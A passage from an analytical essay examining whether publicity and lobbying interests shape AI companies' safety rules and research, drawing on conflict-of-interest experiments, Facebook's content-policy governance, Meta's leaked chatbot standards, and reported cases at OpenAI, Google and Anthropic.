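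The agents realised that their role had affected them, but not by how much. In the version with different types of pay, the buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates were on average $4.2 million below the experts'. In the version with flat fees, 57% of all agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25% were. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" in explaining why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If that is right, bonuses for accuracy and penalties for bias will reduce bias less than one would hope, because people can correct only for a bias they know they have.

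Most of the agents were young people who had answered advertisements, but Moore and colleagues also gave five ambiguous accounting cases to 139 auditors at one of the largest American accounting firms. Auditors asked to imagine that the company in the case had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those asked to imagine that they worked for an outside investor. When the auditors had to work out the right figures themselves, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. The auditors had good reason to be careful, because they had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice.

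Research by the psychologist George Loewenstein and colleagues is closer to judging a rule than valuing a company or checking its accounts is. As Carnegie Mellon University describes it, the research found that doctors and financial planners were biased when they judged conflict-of-interest policies. The idea came from objections to a hospital's new policy. Loewenstein wondered whether they would seem as ridiculous if they appeared to be about another field.

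Self-persuasion would probably affect the factual assumptions a safety rule depends on, such as how far a novice could get with a model's help or how quickly the company would notice misuse. If those assumptions consistently suit the company's public case better than the estimates of testers who don't speak for the company, the rule's author may have talked themselves into them. The direction of the bias depends on what the author says in public. Someone who spends the year warning audiences about dangerous AI would presumably drift towards stricter rules.

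### Drafting for defence

An author with accurate beliefs may still write a weak rule because they expect to have to defend it publicly. If the rule promises a specific number and the company misses it, reporters can quote that number, and the author will have to answer their questions.

There is less experimental evidence for this. Moore and colleagues cite earlier research in which people shifted their judgements towards the known preferences of the audience they had to justify themselves to. For example, auditors who felt accountable to the client were more likely to issue a favourable report than auditors who felt accountable to others in their own firm. Reaching a judgement is only part of drafting a rule, though, so the effect on the wording is an inference.

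Suppose the employee's first draft of the hacking threshold reads:

> The company will not release a model that breaks into a fully patched test network in at least 3 of 20 attempts, with at most two human hints per attempt, until an outside tester finds that the safeguards stop 99% of such attempts.

Then the employee imagines the press briefing in four months' time and rewrites it:

> The company will not release a model that poses a significant risk of enabling sophisticated cyberattacks unless leadership determines that appropriate safeguards are in place.

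The new version is easier to read and arguably sounds stricter, since it covers cyberattacks in general and not just one test. But suppose the finished model breaks in on 5 of 20 attempts, with one hint each time, and the safeguards stop 90% of such attempts. The new version would allow a launch that the first draft would delay, and the employee would still be able to answer every question.

| Question at the briefing | Answer under the first draft | Answer under the second draft |
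|---|---|---|
| Did the model cross the threshold? | Yes, with 5 successes when the most allowed was 2 | No, leadership did not consider the risk significant |
| Does it matter that a person helped? | No, the threshold allows two hints | Yes, a model that needs hints is not yet capable of sophisticated attacks |
| Are the safeguards good enough? | No, they stop 90% and the rule requires 99% | Yes, leadership found them appropriate |
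| Who checked? | An outside tester | The company |

Vague terms such as "significant" and "appropriate" make it hard to prove that the company broke a rule. A discretion clause such as "unless leadership determines" makes this even harder, because almost any decision by leadership then complies.

The employee could also add a promise that the company already keeps, such as testing every major model for hacking ability before release. This promise is precise and easy to check, but if the company has run these tests for two years, it requires nothing new. A framework full of such promises might get good coverage when published without changing anyone's work.

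Discretion can also be justified. The first draft is flawed because it relies on only 20 attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time in the long run would still, by luck, reach 3 successes in about a third of such tests. Engineers could also tune a model to stay just below a published number. An honest expert might therefore prefer the second draft, or something between the two.

Real safety rules contain both kinds of language, and OpenAI's Critical rating of Astra depended partly on the vaguer kind. Scientists who are unsure of their tests also write vaguely, so the wording doesn't show that anyone chose it with reporters in mind.

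Comparing successive versions of a rule can help show whether it was written to be easy to defend in public. That becomes more likely if a later version replaces numbers with adjectives, or an outside check with a decision by leadership, and no test result explains the change. Expensive new commitments are evidence against it. The extra computing for OpenAI's new monitoring is a lot to spend on publicity alone, though good publicity may have been worth a great deal after the Hugging Face breach. An author who expects hostile questions may also write a clearer rule, because reporters can attack a vague one.

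### Who gets to write

A company could end up with the same rule without anyone changing their mind or wording if it chose authors who already agreed with it. *Partisan Advocates*, a Bulletin of Economic Research article that builds on Dewatripont and Tirole's work, presents a model in which partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, presumably because someone who already wants a particular result needs less pay to work for it.

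This could continue after hiring. In the debating competitions, adjudicators gave slightly higher scores to debaters whose factual beliefs already suited their assigned side, although the evidence was only marginally significant. If believers do make slightly better spokespeople, and a company promotes good spokespeople into jobs that include writing rules, believers will gradually come to write the rules without anyone having planned it.

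Small preferences in promotion add up over a career. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a company's junior policy staff favour strict thresholds and half favour lenient ones. At each of three rounds of promotion, the company promotes 40% of the strict group and 60% of the lenient group. About 77% of the staff promoted all three times would favour lenient thresholds.

Invitations to comment can have a similar effect, because people tend to send drafts to colleagues they know and expect to be constructive. OpenAI thanked the contributors to its 2025 framework only as groups, so outsiders can't tell how many of them wanted a stricter text. Critics who aren't invited can still publish objections, but usually only once the rule is final.

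It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company hired someone for views they already held or the person came to believe those views by defending them. Dean Ball, for example, had set out many of his views on AI governance in his newsletter before he joined OpenAI. If his advice on internal rules matches what he says in public, the simplest explanation is that he already held those views. His hiring also doesn't show that OpenAI wanted only agreement, since his manager expected disagreements.

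The selection of writers would show most clearly in the list of contributors and in who left or changed jobs before a revision. Well-known objections might also go unanswered in the rule because none of its writers held them.

### From experiments to AI companies

These effects would probably differ in size at an AI company. Schwardmann and colleagues found effects only about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies, so a gap like the $7.8 million between the two groups of agents would probably shrink in a real workplace. The effects also varied widely by subject. On a motion about using private military companies against terrorism, factual beliefs shifted by more than three times the average, while on a few other motions they didn't shift at all. The effect on beliefs about hacking thresholds could fall anywhere in that range.

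The debaters also argued for about an hour and could then forget the motion, whereas an employee may speak for a company for years, among colleagues who do the same. Longer exposure might strengthen the effect or teach people to correct for it. The debating study followed people only until the next day, so it can't show which is true.

Unlike the debaters, safety staff can check the facts. They would struggle to persuade themselves that a model failed a test when the results show that it passed. Bias can affect their judgment more when the results are ambiguous, as in the auditors' cases, and much of the evidence about dangerous capabilities is ambiguous.

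Some accounting scholars argue that the threat of lawsuits and prosecution keeps real auditors honest, and the participants in Moore and colleagues' experiments faced neither. Moore and colleagues are sceptical because a client's disappointment is immediate, while a penalty is distant and uncertain. Many safety staff also care about preventing harm for its own sake, which in the multitask model would raise b1, perhaps by enough to outweigh the rewards for public work.

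Finally, the experiments mostly measured individual judgements, while several people usually write and review a safety framework. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but if all the contributors spoke for the same company, their errors would tend to run in the same direction and so would not cancel.

A more direct experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could tell a random half of a group of safety experts that they will have to defend their work to reporters, then ask everyone to draft a threshold from the same test results. Independent reviewers could score the drafts for precision and strictness without knowing which half had written them.

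## What happened when Facebook's content rules came under its lobbying department?

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, is the best-documented case of a technology company whose rule-writers reported to its chief lobbyist, the head of public affairs. Public affairs staff could also block some of the rule-writers' proposals. Facebook's content rules determine which posts the company removes, labels or shows to fewer people. Users rely on them, as they do on AI safety rules, and a strict content rule can cause trouble with a government much as a strict capability threshold can delay a launch.

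### How content rules reached the Washington office

Monika Bickert, a former federal prosecutor, led the content policy team, which wrote the Community Standards, Facebook's rules on prohibited speech. Meta's *What Kind of Society Is it Going to Be?* (2019) describes the long debates that went into drafting them. The company discussed possible changes with outside experts at a meeting called the Policy Forum and published the minutes, according to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects First Policy Advisory Opinion Request to Review* (2021).

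Joel Kaplan joined Facebook in 2011 to lead its domestic policy work in Washington, after eight years in George W. Bush's White House. Benjamin Wofford, who profiled Kaplan for WIRED, says in *One Man's Outsized Influence on Facebook* (Hendrix, 2022) that the office then dealt mostly with the company's image, for example by teaching members of Congress to use the site. Kaplan took charge of public policy worldwide in 2014. By October 2016, he and Bickert belonged to the small group of executives who settled the hardest content disputes, according to Fortune (2016).

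Content questions seem to have come to Kaplan, a lobbyist, because they had become political. In December 2015 Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, posted a video of his proposal to ban Muslims from entering the United States. Wofford told Hendrix that the video clearly broke Facebook's rules on hate speech. Kaplan joined an emergency meeting by video from India, spoke first, and warned that removing the post would provoke a Republican backlash. By the end of the meeting the executives had more or less invented the "newsworthiness exemption", which let politicians' statements stay up even if they broke the rules.

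A year later, Facebook staff were reviewing dozens of pages that had spread false news before the election, most of them right-leaning and run from abroad for money. Anchorage Daily News' *How conservatives learned to wield power inside Facebook* (2020), a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, reports that Kaplan objected to removing them all because this would "disproportionately affect conservatives". He wanted time to develop guidelines that the company could defend to its critics. Facebook quickly removed a few of the worst pages and left most of the others. Kaplan's request is an example of drafting rules to protect the company from criticism, although it is also reasonable to want a consistent rule before deleting dozens of pages.

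By 2019 employees were complaining on internal message boards that the teams who wrote and enforced the content rules answered to Kaplan, according to *Facebook staff complained for years about their lobbyists’ power*, the Benton Institute's summary of POLITICO reporting. Public policy staff also helped review sensitive decisions. For instance, if a fact-checker rated a well-known publisher's post as false, someone in public policy could escalate the case and argue against a penalty. Other departments gave their views, and a senior executive might make the final decision. Major changes to the news feed and recommendations went through a similar review before launch.

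### The December 2020 memo

In December 2020 a data scientist who was leaving Facebook posted an internal memo, *Political Influences on Content Policy*. The data scientist argued that the communications and public policy teams regularly gave input on enforcement, new rules and the design of algorithms, and often blocked changes that could hurt powerful politicians. Much of the memo consisted of examples with links to internal discussions.

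Several cases involved publishers that Facebook had classed as repeat offenders for misinformation, a status that brought penalties. In early 2020, public policy staff escalated a number of these cases, mostly on behalf of large conservative publishers such as Breitbart and PragerU. One request described the publisher as "extremely sensitive" and willing to go public with complaints of bias. Another employee had collected similar evidence. Silverman and Mac report in *Facebook Fired An Employee Who Collected Evidence Of Right-Wing Pages* that someone marked a Breitbart case as urgent and that all the strikes against the site disappeared the same day, without explanation.

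In another case from the memo, a 2019 video claimed that abortion is never medically necessary, and fact-checkers rated it false. The page that posted the video lobbied Facebook, and Republican senators complained. Facebook then declared the video ineligible for fact-checking under a draft policy that, as far as the memo's author understood, the company never formally released. The fact-checking network later upheld the rating but found that the fact-checkers should have disclosed the authors' links to advocacy groups, so the complaint had some merit.

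The clearest evidence of a veto dates from July 2020, when someone blocked changes to the way Facebook recommended groups. The written reason was that some political pages would lose traffic and the company could face "accusations of shadow-banning" during the election. This seems to have been the same block that BuzzFeed News described as brief.

The memo also quoted colleagues who blamed the company's organisational structure. An engineering lead wrote that the company was forcing people to pursue both consistent rules and good relations with governments. Another employee had heard from many members of the content policy team that they felt pressure to make recommendations that suited policymakers. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, had publicly made the same criticism, and added that outside the United States the local heads of policy usually came from the ruling party.

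This is good evidence that political considerations entered the reviews, because some participants wrote them down, but weaker evidence of how often they changed the result. The author picked the examples to support a proposal and did not count the cases in which public policy staff lost the argument or had no objection. The memo also relied partly on second-hand evidence, such as a Wall Street Journal report that Facebook's head of public policy in India had opposed penalising a politician for hate speech. A Facebook spokesman had confirmed that she raised concerns about political fallout, but said this "wasn't the sole factor".

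The author thought almost all the American interventions had been for conservative publishers, but that alone doesn't show favouritism. If, hypothetically, 80 of 100 penalised publishers were conservative and public policy staff contested a quarter of the penalties in each group, they would contest 20 for conservatives and 5 for everyone else. Facebook would have had to publish the full list of penalties and appeals to rule out this explanation.

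The author proposed a firewall under which public policy staff would keep their relationships with politicians and explain decisions to them, but take no part in making those decisions. A memo from September 2020 had already proposed something similar. The Irish Times' *Employees pleaded with Facebook to stop letting politicians bend rules*, a Financial Times reprint, quotes the memo's claim that "director-level employees" wanted to formally exclude political considerations.

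Colleagues left mixed comments under the December memo. One thought that Facebook was already removing too much speech and that the author had ignored this. Another agreed with most of the memo but feared that following its advice would make governments more likely to ban, tax or break up the company, and so end whatever good it did. The author asked whether there was any evidence for this, and admitted in another reply that the argument was not fully coherent.

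### Alex Jones and the departing employees

In April 2019 Facebook was preparing to ban Alex Jones, the founder of the conspiracy website Infowars. Under its rule at the time, it would also have removed other users' posts praising him. Slashdot's *Did Facebook Change Its Rules to Placate the Right?* quotes a BuzzFeed News investigation, which found that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had overruled the company's experts. Facebook banned Jones but let the praise stay up. A former policy employee said that Zuckerberg "didn't like the punishment, so he changed the rules". Another described having to invent a new category of rule to fit what Zuckerberg wanted. Both said the change later delayed the removal of militant groups such as the Oath Keepers.

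This episode is better evidence about Zuckerberg than about Kaplan's department, though people often cite it against the department. The content policy team had a rule, and Zuckerberg changed it. A firewall between lobbyists and rule-writers would have made no difference unless it also limited the chief executive, who makes the final decision at Facebook, as at OpenAI.

After the November 2020 election, at least six employees resigned and criticised the company's leaders in farewell posts. Four of them said the policy organisation was an obstacle to their work, and wanted the company reorganised so that the lobbying and content policy teams no longer both reported to Kaplan. People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of the staff, but these four asked for a structural change, which Facebook could have made without dismissing anyone or changing any content rules.

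### Facebook's defence and its rivals' arrangements

Facebook replied that its public policy team was only one of many groups it consulted, that the team understood local conditions, and that no team's opinion counted for more than another's. Business Insider's *A 'lobbyist who has to make the president happy'* (2021) quotes a spokesman who dismissed "warmed over conspiracy theories about the influence of one person". Kaplan told the Washington Post that he had always pushed for fair treatment of publishers whatever their views. When the Financial Times asked what came of the internal discussions about separating the teams, the company declined to answer, according to The Irish Times.

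Reviewers need local knowledge. One in California may not recognise an insult in Hindi or know which party a militia supports. The memo did not dispute this, but argued that translators, regional experts and lawyers could supply the knowledge without working for the lobbying department. It also argued that lobbyists with no influence over content decisions could truthfully tell politicians who asked for favours that the decision wasn't theirs. Politicians presumably ask a company's lobbyists for favours all the time, and they know that lobbyists with influence over those decisions can grant them.

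According to Business Insider, Twitter kept a firewall between its content moderation and policy teams, and Google had the two functions answer to different executives. A commenter on the December memo also mentioned Twitter's separate reporting lines. Separation was therefore practical for large platforms, but there is little evidence on whether it produced better rules. Anchorage Daily News reports that Google and Twitter restricted how precisely politicians could target their advertisements, while Facebook refused to. That fits the theory that lobbyists made Facebook more cautious about offending politicians, but the companies also differed in other ways, including how much campaigns spent with them.

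Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) describes a programme that gave extra review to posts where a mistaken removal would do particular harm. In December 2022 the Oversight Board, a panel that Facebook had set up to review its content decisions, also addressed the reporting line, recommending that the team in charge of these reviews not report to public policy or government relations. It recommended too that independent specialists choose who received the extra review.

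Meta accepted both recommendations "in part". In response to the second, it said that its operations department, which reported separately from public policy, managed the protected list, although the legal and partnerships teams judged eligibility for three of the six categories. Public policy staff would still give advice. Meta wrote that separate reporting structures "help to ensure review is independent from political or economic influence". The departing employees had made a similar argument two years earlier. In response to the first recommendation, however, Meta promised only to keep refining its "guardrails" and made no commitment about reporting lines. It also noted that all teams ultimately report to the same leadership.

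### Partisan politics as a rival explanation

Facebook might have made the same concessions even if its content rules had not come under its lobbying department. Republicans held the White House from 2017, the Justice Department opened a review of large technology companies in 2019, and Trump attacked Facebook by name. A journalism professor who had worked with the company told the Washington Post that it was acting as "a scared company" rather than a conservative one. Zuckerberg also seems to have sincerely believed in leaving political speech alone, which would explain some of the same decisions even if the company had not been afraid.

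The Indian case suggests that the problem went beyond American conservatism. If Stamos was right about local policy heads, Facebook's lobbyists tended to protect whoever was in power, which in Washington meant Republicans for those four years. We would expect this from the conflict of interest, since a lobbyist's job depends on the goodwill of the current government. However, a frightened chief executive would also protect whoever was in power.

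Later events favour the political explanation, at least for the timing. Semafor's *Meta will appoint Republican Joel Kaplan to lead global policy team* (2025) reported that Meta put Kaplan in charge of global policy in January 2025, three weeks before Trump's second inauguration. Within days the company announced new content rules, and Kaplan discussed them on the television programme "Fox and Friends", according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*. The election can explain why the rules changed that month, but the reporting line can't, because employees had been complaining about it since 2019.

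Most of the pressure probably came from politics, and the company's structure made it easier for that pressure to influence the rules. The evidence is strongest for sign-off, because the reason for the July 2020 veto was recorded in writing. The evidence on the reporting line consists mainly of employees' accounts of how the arrangement felt. These are plausible and fairly consistent, but there is no period under a different manager to compare them with.

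### A chief privacy officer who lobbied

Erin Egan was Facebook's chief privacy officer and, for about two years until April 2018, also its head of US public policy. She managed the programme for building privacy into products and led the company's dealings with legislators and regulators on subjects that included privacy, according to ITIF's *Erin Egan*, a biography from that period. A spokesperson said she "wore both hats", according to TechCrunch's *Facebook shuffle brings a new head of US policy*. She kept the privacy job but gave up the lobbying job while Facebook was under intense scrutiny from regulators and legislators, as Benton Institute's *Facebook Replaces Lobbying Executive With Former FCC Chairman Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2018) describes.

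In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook for deceiving users about their control over personal information. Some of the alleged conduct took place while Egan held both posts. But the FTC (2019) blamed the company's practices and did not mention her two posts, so the case is not evidence that her holding both caused the violations.

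The settlement is more useful as a model of how to protect someone whose job is to say no. It required Facebook to appoint compliance officers for its privacy programme and create an independent privacy committee on its board. The committee had to approve the officers, and only the committee, not Zuckerberg or any other manager, could remove them. No manager could sit on the committee (FTC fact sheet). Zuckerberg also could not remove a committee member without cause on his own, because that took two-thirds of the voting shares, which was more than he controlled, according to the FTC's majority statement (2019).

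The officers and Zuckerberg each had to certify every quarter that the company was complying with the order, and a false certification exposed them personally to civil and criminal penalties. An outside assessor had to gather its own evidence and report to the committee, including at meetings without management. Facebook also had to review the privacy effects of every new or changed product before launch and record its decisions. The order runs for 20 years. Two of the five commissioners voted against it.

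These terms change the rewards in the multitask model of job design. A compliance officer who can go to prison for a false statement, and whom the chief executive can't dismiss, has much more reason to be rigorous. The FTC's announced terms did not forbid a compliance officer from also lobbying, but Meta later divided the privacy job anyway. Egan became chief privacy officer for policy and also helps shape legislation on AI and other uses of data, according to Meta's *Erin Egan*. Michel Protti, the other chief privacy officer, leads the privacy work inside product and engineering teams, according to Lawfare.

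### The rules for Meta's chatbots

The question arose for AI in August 2025, when Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) described a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined for staff and contractors what Meta's chatbots could acceptably say, so it is a model behaviour document and not part of Meta's framework for catastrophic risks.

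Horwitz reported that the standards allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to tell a shirtless eight-year-old that their body was a masterpiece, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Chatbots could also make up false claims about a real person if they added a disclaimer, and could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, its examples were not necessarily ideal or even preferable.

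According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children, which a spokesman called "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Meta left other passages that Reuters had pointed out unchanged and declined to provide the new version.

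Senators reacted quickly. Hawley ordered Meta to preserve its records and hand over documents (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025). Markey stressed which departments had approved the rules and called the episode inexplicable (*Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*). Meta later blocked its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers, according to The Decoder (*Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens*, 2025).

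The largest legal consequences for Meta in 2026 concerned its social networks. In August the company settled with attorneys general from across the country, and NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reported sweeping changes to Instagram and Facebook. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) puts the possible total at about $18 billion, including a separate Texas agreement. The measures highlighted in Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), such as daily time limits and night-time blocks for teenagers, govern use of the apps rather than what a chatbot may say. Mills's *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* (2026) reports that New York and California passed child-safety laws for AI in October.

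Public affairs staff signed off on Meta's chatbot rules, including passages about children that anyone reading for bad publicity should have struck out first. The approval therefore doesn't fit the simple story in which lobbyists weaken a rule to protect the company's reputation. Perhaps nobody read all 200 pages closely, or each department assumed that another had checked the difficult parts. Politics may have played some role in the passage on race. The Decoder noted that Meta was also trying to answer complaints about "woke AI" and had hired a right-wing activist to help, though this doesn't show who asked for the passage.

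The document was also internal, and public affairs staff have most reason to care about rules that outsiders will read. They may have paid little attention to a document they never expected to defend. In this case publicity made the rules stricter, because Meta removed the passages about children only after a reporter asked about them.

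## Is there evidence that publicity interests have shaped AI safety documents and research?

Publicity interests have shaped some of the research that AI companies publish, but there is much less evidence that they have shaped safety rules. The most convincing evidence would be a changed text, with a record of who asked for the change and why. Testimony from insiders is weaker, since people remember selectively and some of them left angry, but it can reveal pressure that doesn't show up in any draft. An organisational chart on its own shows only that someone had the opportunity to influence the text. The evidence on Meta's chatbot rules goes further, since public policy staff approved them, but outsiders don't know whether those staff changed any of the wording.

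### OpenAI's economic research team

The best-known case at OpenAI concerns research on jobs and the economy, not safety rules. In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded AGI Readiness, a team under Miles Brundage. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, wrote that the team thought about policies to help both the company and society. Its economic researchers moved to the company's new chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, which summarises a WIRED investigation from December 2025. OpenAI's economists therefore worked under the company's chief lobbyist, much as Facebook's content policy team did.

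Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left in September 2025 and went to METR, an organisation that tests AI models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), he wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team had left in recent months. Four anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had grown more guarded about publishing bad economic news, such as job losses, and preferred good news.

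Cunningham's message is fairly good testimony because he wrote it at the time, for people who knew the team's work and could have contradicted him. But neither Gizmodo nor eWeek mentions a specific paper that OpenAI blocked, or a finding that anyone in global affairs asked the economists to soften. The reporting line is established and the economists' discomfort is well attested, but the link between them is inferred.

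Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who now also manages Dean Ball, responded in an internal memo. He argued that OpenAI is "an actor in the world" as well as a research institution, and that people expect it "to take agency for the outcomes", though he didn't think it should avoid hard subjects. This could mean that the company should work on solutions as well as describe problems, which is hard to object to. It could also mean that a worrying result has to wait until the company has a response to offer, which would restrict an economist whose main interest is an accurate result.

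OpenAI spokesperson Rob Friedlander denied to WIRED that the company suppressed research. He said it had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the work covered disruptions as well as benefits. This doesn't fully answer Cunningham's complaint, and the two could both be right, because a team can publish more and still publish selectively. Suppose a team used to finish and publish ten studies a year, half of them unfavourable to AI. It now finishes twenty, again half unfavourable, but publishes all ten of the favourable ones and only four of the others. Its published output has risen from ten studies to fourteen, while the unfavourable share has fallen from 50% to 29%.

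Unlike the Facebook case, the move in 2024 allows a comparison between periods under different managers. In 2023 OpenAI researchers and an outside economist published *GPTs are GPTs*, which estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers. Under Chatterji, the team reported that AI saved the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. This apparent turn towards good news could reflect the data available, because hardly anyone had used the models at work in 2023 and researchers could only estimate which jobs were exposed, whereas by 2025 they could ask users. In the month Cunningham left, OpenAI also published GDPval, which compares models with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations, and the results are not obviously reassuring for those professionals. Only OpenAI has a list of the studies that the team finished but didn't publish, which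 would be stronger evidence than any of these publications.

### Complaints about safety research

Daniel Kokotajlo was a governance researcher at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. In Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), he alleged a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence. He also said the company's "communications and lobbying wings" had an "increasing amount of influence" over what was appropriate to publish.

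This is the most direct statement by any former OpenAI employee that public affairs affected safety research, but it is rather general, since Kokotajlo didn't name a paper or a reviewer. He was also already a severe critic of the company, which he thought was close to building such a system and not ready for it. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and considered "rigorous debate" about risk crucial, but did not address the point about publications.

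A drop in publications could have other explanations. By Kokotajlo's count, the staff working on these risks had fallen from about 30 to 16, and half as many researchers would write fewer papers under any review process. He also warned of groupthink. What counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on what most people there believe and on their incentives, he said, so he was not surprised that AI companies concluded it would be good for humanity if they won the race. Colleagues might then resist a paper because they sincerely thought it was wrong, even if no lobbyist was involved. This resembles the self-persuasion that Schwardmann and colleagues found among debaters.

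Brundage's complaint was milder. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that OpenAI was so high-profile, "and its outputs reviewed from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him. He accepted that a company needs some limits, and had helped to write OpenAI's publication policies, but the limits had become too much for him. The reviewers could have included lawyers, security staff and product managers as well as the press office. Brundage and Cunningham are not entirely independent witnesses, since Cunningham's team had been part of Brundage's until that month.

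### Google's publication reviews

The best example of a documented change to a text comes from Google. In 2020 the company introduced a "sensitive topics" review, which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. Reuters saw internal documents and reported that December that Google had asked authors in at least three cases not to show its technology in a negative light. One paper was about systems that recommend content, and a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". They then removed all references to Google's products, including a draft's mention of YouTube.

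The manager had also said that the authors didn't need to hide the real challenges. Jeff Dean, who led Google's research, said that month that the company supported research on AI ethics and was working to improve its review process. He was responding to the departure of Timnit Gebru, a leader of Google's ethics team, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models.

Lawyers might have wanted YouTube out of the paper because a company's published research can turn up in a lawsuit. A reviewer could also fairly object if a paper about a whole technology singled out one product without evidence. But neither legal caution nor scientific rigour requires a positive tone. In this case, public relations staff had a formal place in the process, a manager asked for a change in emphasis, and the text changed. The evidence does not include a document in which a public relations employee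 makes the request.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported a different kind of restriction at Google DeepMind. Researchers now needed approval from several colleagues to publish, and papers on generative AI that the laboratory considered strategic had to wait six months. These limits seem mostly meant to keep useful ideas from competitors, which is a commercial interest but not a publicity interest.

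However, one unnamed current employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals. The employee said DeepMind had also blocked a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. The second case is better evidence of concern about appearances, since a laboratory that cared only about competition would have been happy to publish the paper. Both claims come from this one employee, and DeepMind said that it routinely published work on security vulnerabilities.

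### OpenAI's account of GPT-2

In March 2025 Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, accused the company of rewriting its own safety history. OpenAI had just published *How we think about safety and alignment*, which partly discusses GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose full version it had at first withheld for fear of misuse. Nolan (2025) quotes the disputed passage in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. OpenAI wrote that if AI were going to reach human level in one sudden jump, the way to learn about safety would be to treat current models with far more caution than their abilities seemed to call for, and that it had taken this approach with GPT-2. The company now expected gradual progress and preferred "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems, watching how people use them and then improving the safeguards.

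Brundage took part in the discussions about GPT-2 and approved of most of the new document. But he wrote that the 2019 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He said none of the caution had assumed a sudden jump. He worried that the new account set up a burden of proof under which the company should "just keep shipping" unless anyone with a concern has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

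Brundage is right that OpenAI released progressively larger versions of GPT-2 between February and November 2019, but the dates don't establish the motives. Some of his colleagues may well have been cautious because they expected a sudden jump, even if that wasn't his reason. Many researchers outside the company thought at the time that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some called it a publicity stunt. The 2025 document may simply reflect later agreement that the caution had been excessive.

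The document matters here because a company that describes its past caution as a mistake can more easily defend less caution later. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to be offering "potential future justifications" for departing from its earlier standards. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of the company, thought the text felt like "marketing". Neither knew who had drafted it, and OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's questions. Outsiders can check the text against the record, an advantage over the Cunningham case, but nothing connects the disputed passage to public affairs.

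### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets rules that bind the company, which none of the cases above involved. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped its best-known promise.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Anthropic commits not to train or deploy them | Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry; it expects to delay if it leads the field and the risk of catastrophe is significant |
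| Future safeguards | Required once a model reaches a set capability level | A public roadmap of goals, which are not firm commitments |
| Reporting | Assessments of particular models | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances |

The earlier promise covered "models capable of causing catastrophic harm" and, at least on its face, applied whatever other companies did. But under a note in the October 2024 version, Anthropic could already lower its requirements if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to act. The revision moved the treatment of competitors from a note into the main structure of the policy. That is a large change, but smaller than the headline promises suggest when compared.

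Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Tests for dangerous capabilities had proved ambiguous, so it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had done less than the company had hoped in 2023. Some of the strongest security measures were probably beyond any company acting alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, took the change as a sign that methods for assessing risk weren't keeping up with the models.

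Parts of the change are what one would expect if the rule had been drafted to be easy to defend. Anthropic replaced a firm promise with conditions that its own leaders judge, such as whether the company is ahead and whether a risk is significant. No test result explains the change, though Anthropic lists ambiguous tests among its reasons.

But the revision was poor publicity. Time reported in its headline that Anthropic had dropped its flagship safety pledge. Public affairs staff would more likely have kept the promise and let its key terms become vague, because few readers would have noticed. The regular risk reports and outside reviews also give critics new material. Anthropic may have preferred a week of bad press in February to a broken promise later, and a far-sighted press office might well have advised that, but there is no sign that one did. Under the previous version of the policy,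 the chief executive and the officer responsible for it proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust that helps choose the board's members.

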